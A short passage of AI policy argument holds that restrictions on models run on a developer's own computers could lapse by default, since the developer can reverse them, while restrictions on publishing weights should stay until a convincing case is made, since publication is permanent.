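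The default for lifting a restriction should depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a restriction could expire on a fixed date unless someone gives a specific reason to extend it, since the developer can restore it if something goes wrong. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so a restriction on publishing them should stay until someone has made a convincing case for lifting it.
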